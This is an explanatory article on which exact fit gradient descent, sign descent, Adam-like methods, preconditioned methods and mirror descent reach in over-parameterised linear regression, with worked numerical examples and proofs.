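# Gradient descent and sign gradient descent in over-parameterised linear regression: which solution each one reaches

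## The problem: many weight vectors fit the data, and the optimiser picks one

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. A model of house prices might multiply the floor area by one weight and the age of the building by another, then add the two. Training means choosing weights that bring the predictions close to the labels, the known answers for the training examples. With many more examples than weights, one choice of weights usually fits best, and any sound method finds it. When there are more weights than examples, infinitely many weight vectors can reproduce every label exactly. They all have zero training error, so which one the model ends up with depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step.

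Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how strongly the training error changes with that weight. Sign gradient descent (sign descent or signGD for short) uses only the direction of that change, up or down, and moves every weight by the same amount. Both can fit the same training data perfectly and still make different predictions on new inputs.

### The exact fits form a line

Suppose there are n training examples with d features each. The inputs are the rows of a matrix X, and the labels form a vector y. A weight vector w gives the predictions Xw, and the squared loss is

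L(w) = ½‖Xw − y‖²,

half the sum of the squared errors. The model is over-parameterised when d is larger than n. A weight vector with Xw = y has zero training error and is an interpolating solution. One exists for any labels whatever, provided that no training input is a linear combination of the others. Two identical inputs with different labels, for example, would rule it out.

The smallest interesting case has one example and two weights. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) both use the input (1, 2) with the label 1. An exact fit must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. This equation describes a line in the (w₁, w₂) plane, and every point on the line is an interpolating solution. Here are five of them, with their predictions for the training input and for a new input (1, 0), and three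 measures of their size.

| Weights | Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction for (1, 0) | l1 norm | l2 norm | l-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1/2) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1/5, 2/5) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.447 | 0.4 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.471 | 0.333 |
| (3, −1) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.162 | 3 |

The predictions for (1, 0) range from 0 to 3, and other points on the line would give any other number. The weight vectors do agree on some new inputs. For (2, 4), which is twice the training input, all five predict 2.

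The correct prediction depends on how the labels were generated. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) uses the standard model, in which a fixed but unknown weight vector generates the labels, with added noise. A fit's quality is its expected squared error on a new example. The correct prediction for (1, 0) would be 0 if the true weights here were (0, 1/2), and 1 if they were (1, 0). One training example cannot distinguish these cases, and in general n examples cannot determine d unknown weights when d is larger than n.

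The last three columns of the table give the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the l2 or Euclidean norm is the ordinary length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the entries. For the vector (3, −4) they are 7, 5 and 4. Which fit has the smallest weights depends on the norm. On this line, (0, 1/2) has the smallest l1 norm, (1/5, 2/5) the smallest l2 norm and (1/3, 1/3) the smallest l-infinity norm. The l2 minimiser is called the minimum-norm solution.

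### Residual, gradient, and the directions that training cannot see

The residual is the label minus the prediction, r = y − Xw, with one entry per training example. At w = (1, 1) the model predicts 3 where the label is 1, so the residual is −2. The gradient collects the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and for squared loss it is

∇L(w) = Xᵀ(Xw − y) = −Xᵀr.

The gradient entry for weight j is the sum, over all examples, of the residual times the value of feature j, with the sign flipped. At w = (1, 1) the gradient is 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4). Both entries are positive, so lowering either weight reduces the loss, and at first the loss falls twice as fast when the second weight is lowered. Sutherland (2023), in the lecture notes *Implicit Regularization*, averages the squared errors instead of halving their sum, which multiplies the gradient by 2/n. This constant rescales the steps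 of gradient descent but doesn't affect sign descent, because multiplying by a positive number leaves the signs unchanged.

Since −Xᵀr is a combination of the training inputs, every gradient lies in the row space of X, the set of all such combinations. In the example the row space consists of the multiples of (1, 2). At right angles to it lies the null space, the set of directions that change no training prediction. Here these are the multiples of (2, −1), because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Any weight vector splits uniquely into a part from each space. For instance,

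(1, 0) = (1/5, 2/5) + (4/5, −2/5),

where the first part lies in the row space and produces the entire training prediction, and the second lies in the null space and contributes nothing to it. All the interpolating solutions share the row-space part (1/5, 2/5) and differ only in what they add from the null space. In larger problems the freedom is much greater. With 100 linearly independent training inputs and 1,000 weights, the null space has 900 dimensions.

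An optimiser's implicit bias is its tendency to reach one particular interpolating solution even though all of them have the same loss. The optimiser's endpoint is the weight vector it converges to. Many authors write "implicit regularisation" instead, and Sutherland prefers that term because "bias" sounds like a fault when the effect is often welcome. Zhao cautions, however, that an algorithm can behave as if it favoured certain solutions even when those solutions don't predict well. The choice of squared loss is not very important here because, as Gunasekar and colleagues point out, any loss with a unique finite minimum at the correct label has the same set of exact fits. One example is the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors.

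### One step of each method

Both methods start from some weight vector, usually zero, and repeat a simple update. With step size η, gradient descent uses

w ← w − η∇L(w) = w + ηXᵀr,

and sign descent uses

w ← w − η sign(∇L(w)) = w + η sign(Xᵀr),

where the sign function acts on each entry separately and returns +1, −1 or, for an entry that is exactly zero, 0.

The two-weight example starts at w = (0, 0) with η = 0.1. The prediction is 0, the residual is 1 and the gradient is (−1, −2). Gradient descent moves to (0.1, 0.2), with the second weight moving twice as far as the first because its gradient entry is twice as large. Sign descent moves to (0.1, 0.1). The prediction for the training input is now 0.5 with gradient descent and 0.3 with sign descent.

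In this example, gradient descent halves its residual at every step, so its steps shrink and it settles towards (1/5, 2/5), the minimum-norm solution. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) traces this result for linear regression to work from 1996. Sign descent takes steps of the same length however small the error is. It passes through (0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3), overshoots to (0.4, 0.4), where the prediction is 1.2, then returns to (0.3, 0.3) and keeps alternating between these two points. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (2026) notes that sign descent with a constant step size does not converge but stalls at an error that depends on the step size. To converge, it therefore needs either a step size that shrinks during training or the idealisation of infinitely small steps, called sign flow. In this example,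 both lead to (1/3, 1/3), the fit with the smallest l-infinity norm. A theorem for a single training example in Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, confirms this.

The difference is larger with a third feature whose value is very small. Let the training input be (1, 2, 0.01), still with label 1. The first step of gradient descent from zero goes to (0.1, 0.2, 0.001), while that of sign descent goes to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Gradient descent barely changes the third weight, but sign descent changes it as much as the others, so the two would give very different predictions for a new input with a large third feature.

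### Steepest descent in a norm

Gradient descent and sign gradient descent are both forms of steepest descent. A small step v from the current weights w changes the loss L by approximately ∇L(w)·v, the dot product of the gradient and the step. This linear approximation is called the linearised loss. Steepest descent takes the step of a given length that lowers the linearised loss most, so the step depends on the norm used to measure length.

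For the same gradient (−1, −2), the best step of length at most 0.1 depends on the norm used to measure length. Under the l2 norm, the best step points directly opposite the gradient, at about (0.045, 0.089), and lowers the linearised loss by 0.224. Under the l-infinity norm, each entry can be as large as 0.1 in absolute value regardless of the others, so the best step is (0.1, 0.1), which lowers the linearised loss by 0.3. Under the l1 norm, the absolute values of the entries can sum to at most 0.1, so the best step changes only the entry with the steepest slope. That step is (0, 0.1), and it lowers the linearised loss by 0.2. The l2 norm gives gradient descent, the l-infinity norm gives sign descent, and the l1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time.

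Sign descent matches steepest descent under the l-infinity norm only up to step length. The usual formulation of steepest descent adds a penalty proportional to the squared step length instead of fixing the length in advance. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, show that the solution under the l-infinity norm is the sign vector multiplied by the l1 norm of the gradient. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, treat this multiplier as part of the step size, but it makes a practical difference because it shrinks as the error shrinks. With the multiplier and η = 0.1, the two-weight example moves from zero to (0.3, 0.3) and then approaches (1/3, 1/3), with each step reducing the residual to a tenth of its previous value. Without the multiplier, the weights bounce back and forth. The definition of steepest descent describes a single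 step and doesn't specify where a long sequence of steps ends.

### Why anyone studies sign descent

Sign descent is useful in distributed training, where machines must exchange gradients, because a sign takes only one bit per weight, as Balles and colleagues note. The larger reason to study it is the optimiser Adam. According to Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, most industrial and open-source models rely on Adam or a close relative. Developers have trained some very large language models, including Kimi K2, with a newer optimiser called Muon, but Qu and colleagues still describe Adam as dominant, and Muon users typically keep Adam for parameters that are not matrices.

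Adam maintains two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ after t steps, which gives corrected values m̂ and v̂. The update is

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

The stability constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. The division acts as a preconditioner, a rule that rescales or transforms the gradient before the optimiser steps. Setting β₁ = β₂ = 0 switches off the averaging. If ε is also 0, the division gives g/√(g²) = g/|g|, the sign of g, and Adam becomes sign descent. Adam resembles sign descent because it grew out of RMSprop, which its inventors described in 2012 as a mini-batch version of using only the gradient's sign, as Bernstein and Newhouse recount.

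Even with the averaging on, Adam's first step is essentially a sign step, because the corrections make m̂ equal to g and v̂ equal to g². In the two-weight example, with the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 and with η = 0.1, the first step takes the weights to (0.1, 0.1) and the second adds 0.098 to each. The two weights stay equal, apart from the tiny effect of ε, because with one training example their gradient entries keep the same ratio, which the division cancels. With several examples, the ratio changes from step to step, so Adam moves the weights by different amounts.

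That difference is the first thing the simplification drops. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, rewrote the ratio, with ε left out, as

m/√v = sign(m) × 1/√(1 + (v − m²)/m²).

The quantity v − m² estimates how much the gradient entry has varied. If an entry's running mean and running mean square are both 1, it has been steady and the factor is 1. If the mean is still 1 but the mean square is 4, the factor is 1/2 and Adam moves that weight half as far. Most of this variation normally comes from computing gradients on small random batches of data. When every step uses the full data set, it comes only from the gradient changing along the path.

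Sign descent also leaves out momentum, using the sign of the latest gradient where Adam uses the sign of an average over many steps. It leaves out ε too, which matters precisely when a model fits its data exactly, because the gradients vanish with the residuals and √v̂ eventually falls below ε. For a steady gradient entry of 10⁻¹⁰ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the ratio in Adam's update is about 0.01 instead of 1. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* observes that Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum in this regime.

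In 2020 Balles and colleagues tested how much these omissions matter in practice by training small image networks with the variance factors either shuffled at random among the weights or replaced by their average. Both versions performed much like ordinary Adam. In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that sign descent with momentum comes close to Adam on language tasks when each step uses the whole data set, but does poorly with small batches. Orvieto and Gower (2025) ran the most thorough test since then, training more than 1,300 language models for *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*. At 160 million parameters, Adam reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 21.86, sign descent with momentum 23.23, plain sign descent 36.78, and stochastic gradient descent with momentum 53.62. Sign descent with momentum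 therefore closes 96% of the gap between stochastic gradient descent and Adam, though Adam reaches the same result with three quarters of the training budget. Plain sign descent, the version in the update rule above, closes only about half of the gap.

Papers from 2026 mostly refine the interpretation of Adam as sign descent. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) treats Adam as signed momentum with a step size that varies with the signal-to-noise ratio of each gradient entry. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) concludes that sign descent may describe Adam better than the older view of Adam as an approximate natural-gradient method, which measures steps by their effect on the model's predictions.

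Nearly all of this evidence concerns how quickly the loss falls. It is less relevant to which exact fit an optimiser reaches because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, large language models usually train for less than one pass over their data and never get near zero loss. Balles and Hennig provide more relevant evidence. On the image data set CIFAR-100, sign descent with momentum behaved almost identically to Adam in training and testing, and both reached a lower training loss but a worse test result than stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Sign descent is therefore a reasonable stand-in for Adam, and linear regression is the setting where we can work out its behaviour by hand.

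### Three questions

The first question is which of the infinitely many interpolating solutions gradient descent and sign descent each reach, given X, y and a starting point.

The two methods may also differ in the weights they give irrelevant features. A feature is irrelevant if it carries no information about the label of a new example, though it may correlate by chance with the labels in a small training sample. Both methods respond to such chance correlations. In the three-feature example, sign descent's first step changed the weight on a barely present feature as much as the weights on the main ones, so the method could plausibly build up larger weights on irrelevant features than gradient descent does. One step is not enough to determine whether this happens over a whole training run, or how large those weights become.

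The last question is which endpoint has the smaller error on new data. Neither is always better, because the true weights could be either (1/5, 2/5) or (1/3, 1/3), both of which appear in the table of exact fits, and the endpoint that matches them predicts better. The answer depends on properties of the data, such as how many features matter and how large their values are.

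## Computing where gradient descent ends

When the training inputs are linearly independent and the step size is not too large, gradient descent from zero converges to

w_mn = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

the minimum-norm solution. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, call this fact elementary, and the proof needs little more than the row space, the null space and Pythagoras's theorem. A case with two training examples and three weights makes each step easy to check. The inputs are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 0), and the labels are 1 and 10. An exact fit must satisfy

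w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 10.

The null space consists of the multiples of (−3, 1, 2), because adding that vector to the weights changes neither left-hand side.

### The proof

Each step of gradient descent adds ηXᵀr to the weights. If the weights start at zero, then after t steps they equal Xᵀa, where a is η times the sum of the residuals so far, so they stay in the row space of X. In the example with η = 0.1, the first two steps give (1.1, 3.1, 0.1) and (0.73, 2.65, −0.23), both orthogonal to (−3, 1, 2).

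The row space contains exactly one interpolating solution. To find it, substitute w = Xᵀa into Xw = y, which gives XXᵀa = y, a system of n equations in n unknowns. The matrix XXᵀ is invertible: if XXᵀa = 0, then aᵀXXᵀa = ‖Xᵀa‖² = 0, so the combination Xᵀa of the training inputs is zero, and for independent inputs this forces a = 0. Hence a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and multiplying by Xᵀ gives the formula for w_mn. In the example XXᵀ has rows (3, 4) and (4, 10), the solution is a = (−15/7, 13/7), and

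w_mn = (−2/7, 24/7, −15/7).

Its entries sum to 1, and −2/7 + 72/7 = 10, so it fits both labels. Its dot product with (−3, 1, 2) is 6/7 + 24/7 − 30/7 = 0.

Every other interpolating solution is w_mn + z for some non-zero z in the null space. Since z is at right angles to w_mn,

‖w_mn + z‖² = ‖w_mn‖² + ‖z‖²,

and w_mn is the shortest of them all. In the example z = c(−3, 1, 2) for some number c, and the squared l2 norm is 115/7 + 14c².

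| Interpolating solution | c | Squared l2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (−3.5, 4.5, 0) | 15/14 | 32.5 |
| (−2/7, 24/7, −15/7) | 0 | 16.43 |
| (1, 3, −3) | −3/7 | 19 |

The argument so far shows where gradient descent ends if it reaches an exact fit. Zhao states that condition explicitly because, for non-linear models, showing that training reaches zero error can be much harder than identifying the solution it would select. For linear regression, we can determine whether the condition holds by analysing the residual.

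### The speed of fitting along each direction

Substituting the update into r = y − Xw shows that one step turns the residual r into (I − ηXXᵀ)r. As *Refresh or Realize?* (2026) derives by induction, the residual after t steps from zero is

r = (I − ηXXᵀ)ᵗ y.

The singular value decomposition separates this into independent pieces. It supplies n unit vectors uᵢ at right angles to one another in the space of labels, matching unit vectors vᵢ in the row space, and singular values σᵢ such that Xvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. Each step multiplies the part of the residual along uᵢ by 1 − ησᵢ², so after t steps gradient descent has fitted a fraction

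1 − (1 − ησᵢ²)ᵗ

of the labels' component in that direction. All the fractions tend to 1 if η lies between 0 and 2/σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, give the corresponding limit for a loss averaged over examples.

In the three-weight example, σ₁² is about 11.82 and σ₂² about 1.18, so the step size must stay below 0.169. At η = 0.1, the first step along the first direction overshoots to 118% of the distance to the endpoint, and the second brings it back to 97%. Along the second direction, gradient descent covers 12% of the distance after one step, 22% after two, 72% after ten and 99.8% after fifty. After ten steps, the weights are about (0.10, 3.17, −1.44), and most of the remaining distance to the endpoint is in the third weight.

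This difference in speed explains why stopping early resembles ridge regression, which adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. Ridge regression fits a fraction σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) along each direction, and its solution also approaches w_mn as λ shrinks to zero. With λ = 1, the natural match for ten steps of size 0.1, ridge regression fits 92% and 54% along the two directions, while gradient descent fits 100% and 72%. Wu and colleagues prove that, on every linear regression problem whose noise averages to zero, gradient descent with a stopping time inversely proportional to the penalty has an excess error at most a constant multiple of ridge regression's, and on some problems a far smaller one. Stark and Steinberger show that when the true weights are spread at random over all directions, even the best stopping time does worse than the best penalty, except in degenerate cases. The results are compatible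 because the constant multiple allows early stopping to do modestly worse. A 2019 bound they cite implies that its error is at most 1.69 times ridge regression's in their setting.

If some training inputs are linear combinations of others, XXᵀ has no inverse, but every iterate still lies in the row space of X. *Refresh or Realize?* shows that gradient descent then reaches the shortest weight vector that minimises training error, whether or not an exact fit exists.

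### Starting away from zero

Gradient descent can't change the null-space part of its starting point. Starting from w₀, it converges to w_mn plus the projection of w₀ onto the null space. Stark and Steinberger state this formula, as does Josz (2026) in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*. The endpoint is the interpolating solution nearest to w₀ in Euclidean distance.

The starting point (0, 0, 1), for instance, has null-space part (−3/7, 1/7, 2/7), so gradient descent ends at (−5/7, 25/7, −13/7). The starting point (1, 1, 1) is a training input, so it has no null-space part and gradient descent ends exactly at w_mn. Starting at zero is therefore sufficient but not necessary for reaching the minimum-norm solution.

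A random start rarely has this property. On average, 90% of the start's squared length remains in the endpoint when there are 1,000 weights and 100 linearly independent training inputs, and the starting weights are drawn independently with mean zero and equal variance.

### The null-space identity

The same reasoning works for any optimiser that converges to an exact fit. The row-space part of its endpoint is w_mn, which all interpolating solutions share, and the null-space part is whatever the start and the updates have put there. Writing N = I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X for the projection onto the null space,

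endpoint = w_mn + N(w₀ + sum of all updates).

If the weights start at zero, they end at the minimum-norm solution plus the null-space component of the sum of all updates. In the three-weight example, it is enough to track the dot product of the weights with (−3, 1, 2). Dividing it by 14 gives c in the table above.

Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization*, project any optimiser's interpolating solution onto the row space, which recovers the minimum-norm solution, w_mn. Shah, Basu and colleagues (2020), in *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression*, track the row-space and null-space parts of the weights over time. For a broad class of adaptive methods, the row-space part converges to w_mn while the null-space part grows and then levels off, provided that the additions to it have a finite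 sum.

Shah and colleagues tested how the null-space part of Adagrad's solution affects test error. With 50 features and 10 examples, the error was 81.56 for gradient descent and 76.94 for diagonal Adagrad, which divides each gradient entry by a running measure of its past size. Projecting Adagrad's preconditioner onto the row space removed the null-space part and gave an error of 81.65, almost the same as for gradient descent. With 40 examples, the three errors were 18.62, 19.56 and 18.65, in the same order. The null-space part therefore lowered Adagrad's error with 10 examples and raised it with 40.

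### Variants that keep the endpoint

A variant of gradient descent that converges to an exact fit reaches the same solution as gradient descent from the same start if its updates stay in the row space. Mini-batch updates do, because each mini-batch gradient is a linear combination of training inputs. Momentum adds a multiple of the previous step, which lies in the row space if the first step did. Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that neither mini-batches nor momentum changes the endpoint, though their result for momentum assumes a start at zero. The same argument works for momentum from any other start if the initial velocity is zero. Varying the step size during training doesn't change the endpoint either, as long as the method still converges to an exact fit.

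Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, and gradient clipping does so only when the length exceeds a threshold. Both rescale the gradient without changing its direction. In *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026) prove a theorem for such isotropic preconditioners, whose scaling depends only on the gradient's length. For any batch size and a small enough fixed step size, the iterates converge to the interpolating solution nearest the start, and a bound on their expected squared distance from that solution shrinks by a constant factor per step. The theorem requires a smooth rule, so it covers normalised gradient descent only when a small constant is added to the length before dividing. Without that constant, the weights could not settle at a fixed step size, for the same reason as in sign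 descent.

All of this depends on the model being linear. Josz applies normalised gradient descent to the loss (xy − 1)², whose minima form two curves. With slowly shrinking steps, the method almost surely reaches (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the minima where the loss is flattest. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps x² − y² constant, so from most starting points it ends elsewhere.

Some preconditioners that mix the weights also pass the test. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, consider the matrix (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, which second-order methods build from the training inputs. Because

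(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

the preconditioned step is again a combination of those inputs. It changes the speed along each singular direction but not the endpoint. The full-matrix forms of Adagrad and Adam behave in the same way, as Vaswani and colleagues prove, but the diagonal forms used in practice offer no such guarantee. For models with several outputs, Ghane and colleagues extend the result to preconditioners that recombine the gradient's columns, including one related to a smoothed form of Muon's update.

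Rules that treat each gradient entry separately usually fail the test. Ghane and colleagues work through a case with the input (1, 2), the label 0 and the start (1, 1), where gradient descent would end at (0.4, −0.2). Their rule adds to the gradient a copy in which each entry is moved towards zero by 1, stopping at zero. The initial gradient is (3, 6), so the rule steps along −(5, 11). With η = 0.1 this leads to (0.5, −0.1), where both gradient entries are below 1 and the copy is therefore zero. The method is then ordinary gradient descent and ends at (0.44, −0.22). The identity gives the same answer. The first update, (−0.5, −1.1), has null-space part (0.04, −0.02), and later updates have no null-space part. A step size of 0.12 would end at (0.448, −0.224), so here the step size also affects which exact fit the method reaches. Sign descent also works entry by entry, and its updates in the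 three-weight example leave the row space too.

### Fixed preconditioners

A fixed preconditioner multiplies every gradient by the same positive definite matrix P, so that the update is w ← w + ηPXᵀr. A change of variables reduces it to gradient descent. Write w = P^½u. Then u follows ordinary gradient descent on the transformed data XP^½ and, from zero, reaches the shortest u that fits. Since ‖u‖² = wᵀP⁻¹w, the original weights end at

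w = PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y,

the interpolating solution with the smallest value of wᵀP⁻¹w. Amari and colleagues and Vaswani and colleagues both give this result, and the latter add that from a start w₀ the endpoint is w₀ + PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀). The step size does not appear in either formula.

If P is diagonal with entries pⱼ, the method minimises the sum of wⱼ²/pⱼ, so a larger pⱼ penalises weight j less. In the three-weight example, P = diag(1, 1, 2) doubles the step size for the third weight and moves the endpoint to (0.25, 3.25, −2.5). Its squared l2 norm is 16.88, a little above the minimum of 16.43, but its weighted sum is lower, at 13.75 compared with 14.13 for w_mn. As p₃ rises from 0 towards infinity, the endpoint moves from (−3.5, 4.5, 0) towards (1, 3, −3), the other two solutions in the table.

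Multiplying feature j by √pⱼ and running ordinary gradient descent gives the same predictions. The units used to record a feature therefore affect which exact fit gradient descent reaches.

A weighted norm helps explain which solution an optimiser reaches only when P is known in advance. Vaswani and colleagues show how to construct a preconditioner for any interpolating solution an optimiser reaches, so that the solution minimises the corresponding weighted norm. Finding such a norm after training therefore does not explain why the optimiser reached that solution. When P comes from outside the training sample, the norm can express a definite preference among interpolating solutions. Amari and colleagues take P to be the inverse of the features' true covariance matrix, for features with mean zero. Gradient descent with this P finds the interpolating solution whose predictions have the smallest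 average square over the whole population of inputs.

### Mirror descent

Mirror descent replaces the quadratic form wᵀP⁻¹w with a more general strictly convex function ψ, called the potential. It takes the gradient step on ∇ψ(w) instead of on w:

∇ψ(w_new) = ∇ψ(w) − η∇L(w).

With ψ(w) = ½‖w‖² this is gradient descent, and with ψ(w) = ½wᵀP⁻¹w it is gradient descent with the fixed preconditioner P. The matching measure of distance is the Bregman divergence,

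D(w, w₀) = ψ(w) − ψ(w₀) − ∇ψ(w₀)·(w − w₀),

the gap at w between ψ and its tangent at w₀. In 2018 Gunasekar and colleagues proved that whenever mirror descent from w₀ converges to an exact fit, it reaches the one with the smallest D(w, w₀). The proof follows the one for gradient descent. All gradients of the loss lie in the row space, so ∇ψ(w) − ∇ψ(w₀) does too. That difference is also the gradient of the divergence with respect to w. At the endpoint it is therefore orthogonal to every direction that preserves the exact fit, which is the condition for a minimum of a convex function over the interpolating solutions.

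Suppose mirror descent uses the entropy potential ψ(w), the sum of wⱼ log wⱼ − wⱼ over positive weights, and starts at (1, 1) with a single input (1, 2) and label 1. The gradient of ψ has entries log wⱼ, so it is zero at the start. At the endpoint, (log w₁, log w₂) must therefore be a multiple of (1, 2), which means w₂ = w₁². Fitting the label also requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so the endpoint is (1/2, 1/4). Gradient descent from the same start ends at (3/5, 1/5).

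Mini-batches leave mirror descent's endpoint unchanged, as they do for gradient descent. Gunasekar and colleagues find that when mirror descent starts at the minimiser of ψ, applying momentum to ∇ψ(w) also leaves the endpoint unchanged. Applying momentum to the weights themselves can move ∇ψ(w) out of the row space, and the endpoint then depends on the momentum and the step sizes.

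## Computing where sign descent ends when the data allow a formula

The null-space identity gives sign descent's endpoint once we know the sum of its updates. That sum is usually hard to find because each gradient entry can change sign at a different time. With one training example, all the signs flip together and the sum has a simple formula. The same happens with several examples if the data satisfy a condition published in 2017.

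### One training example

Let the input be x and its label y. The gradient at w is (w·x − y)x, so every step moves the weights forwards or backwards along the same vector, sign(x). After t steps from zero the weights are

wₜ = aₜ sign(x)

for some number aₜ. Since x·sign(x) = ‖x‖₁, the prediction is aₜ‖x‖₁, and the fit is exact when aₜ = y/‖x‖₁. The gap dₜ = aₜ − y/‖x‖₁ follows the rule

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − ηₜ sign(dₜ).

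Qu and colleagues prove that dₜ tends to zero from any starting value if the step sizes ηₜ are positive, shrink to zero and have an infinite sum. A step changes the size of a non-zero gap from |dₜ| to | |dₜ| − ηₜ |, which is never more than the larger of |dₜ| and ηₜ. For any tolerance δ > 0, all the step sizes are below δ from some step onwards. After that, each step reduces a gap of at least δ by the full ηₜ, and because the remaining step sizes have an infinite sum, the gap eventually falls below δ. It then stays below δ, since both |dₜ| and ηₜ are smaller than δ. This holds for every δ, so the gap tends to zero.

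For the input (1, 2) with label 1, steps of 0.1/t satisfy both conditions. The two weights rise together, pass 1/3 at the sixteenth step and stay within 0.006 of it from then on. Steps that halve each time (0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on) shrink too quickly. They add up to 0.2, so the weights never get beyond (0.2, 0.2), where the prediction is 0.6.

The endpoints of the two methods from zero are therefore

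sign descent: y sign(x)/‖x‖₁
gradient descent: y x/‖x‖₂².

They coincide only if all the non-zero entries of x have the same absolute value. Sign descent's endpoint has the smallest l-infinity norm of any exact fit, by a one-line argument known as Hölder's inequality. Any w that fits the label satisfies

|y| = |w·x| ≤ |w₁||x₁| + … + |w_d||x_d| ≤ ‖w‖∞‖x‖₁,

so its largest entry is at least |y|/‖x‖₁ in absolute value, and sign descent's endpoint attains this bound. If some feature is zero in the training example, other fits attain it too, because the weight on that feature doesn't affect the prediction. Sign descent leaves such a weight at its starting value, and so does gradient descent.

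From another starting point w₀, sign descent ends at w₀ + (y − w₀·x) sign(x)/‖x‖₁. Of all the solutions that fit the data, this is one with the smallest change from w₀ in the l-infinity norm, but it need not have the smallest norm. In the two-weight example, starting from (0, 1), sign descent ends at (−1/3, 2/3) and gradient descent ends at (−1/5, 3/5).

Qu and colleagues prove the theorem for models with several outputs, where each output has its own row of weights and each row behaves as described above. For a single training example, they show that an idealised version of Muon reaches the same endpoint as gradient descent. When they ran Adam on a toy regression problem, it converged to the fit with the smallest l-infinity norm, as sign descent does in the theorem.

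### How each method divides the prediction among the features

Feature j contributes wⱼxⱼ to the prediction. Dividing by y gives its share, and substituting the two endpoints gives

gradient descent: xⱼ²/‖x‖₂²
sign descent: |xⱼ|/‖x‖₁.

The shares are never negative and add up to 1. If one feature is a tenth the size of another, its share is a hundredth of the other's under gradient descent but a tenth of it under sign descent.

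This matters most when there are many small features. For example, an input with label 1 might have one entry of 1 followed by 100 entries of 0.1. Then ‖x‖₂² = 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 and ‖x‖₁ = 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11.

| | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the large feature | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| Weight on each small feature | 0.05 | 0.091 |
| Share of the large feature | 50% | 9.1% |
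| Combined share of the small features | 50% | 90.9% |
| l2 norm of the weights | 0.707 | 0.914 |
| l-infinity norm of the weights | 0.5 | 0.091 |

Both methods fit the label exactly, but 10/11 of sign descent's prediction comes from the small features. If a new input has the same large feature but every small feature is zero, gradient descent's model predicts 0.5 and sign descent's predicts 0.091. Spreading the weight over the small features may be sensible if they are 100 weak measurements of the same quantity, but if they are irrelevant, most of sign descent's prediction comes from noise.

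With k small features of size a beside one feature of size 1, their combined share is ka²/(1 + ka²) under gradient descent and ka/(1 + ka) under sign descent. For a = 0.1, they account for half the prediction once there are 100 of them under gradient descent, but only 10 are enough under sign descent. In general, sign descent gives a feature a larger share than gradient descent does exactly when

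0 < |xⱼ| < ‖x‖₂²/‖x‖₁.

In the example this threshold is 2/11, or about 0.18, which lies between the two feature sizes.

A change of units therefore affects gradient descent more than sign descent. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the feature by 100, so its share relative to any other feature grows by a factor of 10,000 under gradient descent and 100 under sign descent.

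### Several examples that keep the weights on one line

With several examples, the residuals can shrink at different rates, and the gradient can then change direction. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, identified a case in which this doesn't happen. Let

s = sign(Xᵀy).

The vector Xᵀy is the negative gradient at zero, so s is the direction of sign descent's first step. The condition is that

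Xs = cy

for some number c. In words, moving all the weights by the same amount in the directions of the first step must change the predictions in proportion to the labels. An equivalent statement is that some multiple of s fits the data exactly. Wilson and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 states that Adagrad, RMSProp and Adam, started at zero, then all converge to that fit, which is s/c.

In a small example, the inputs are (3, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1), both with label 1. Then Xᵀy = (4, 3, 1) and s = (1, 1, 1). The features of each input sum to 4, so Xs = (4, 4) and the condition holds with c = 4. The predicted endpoint is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which fits both labels.

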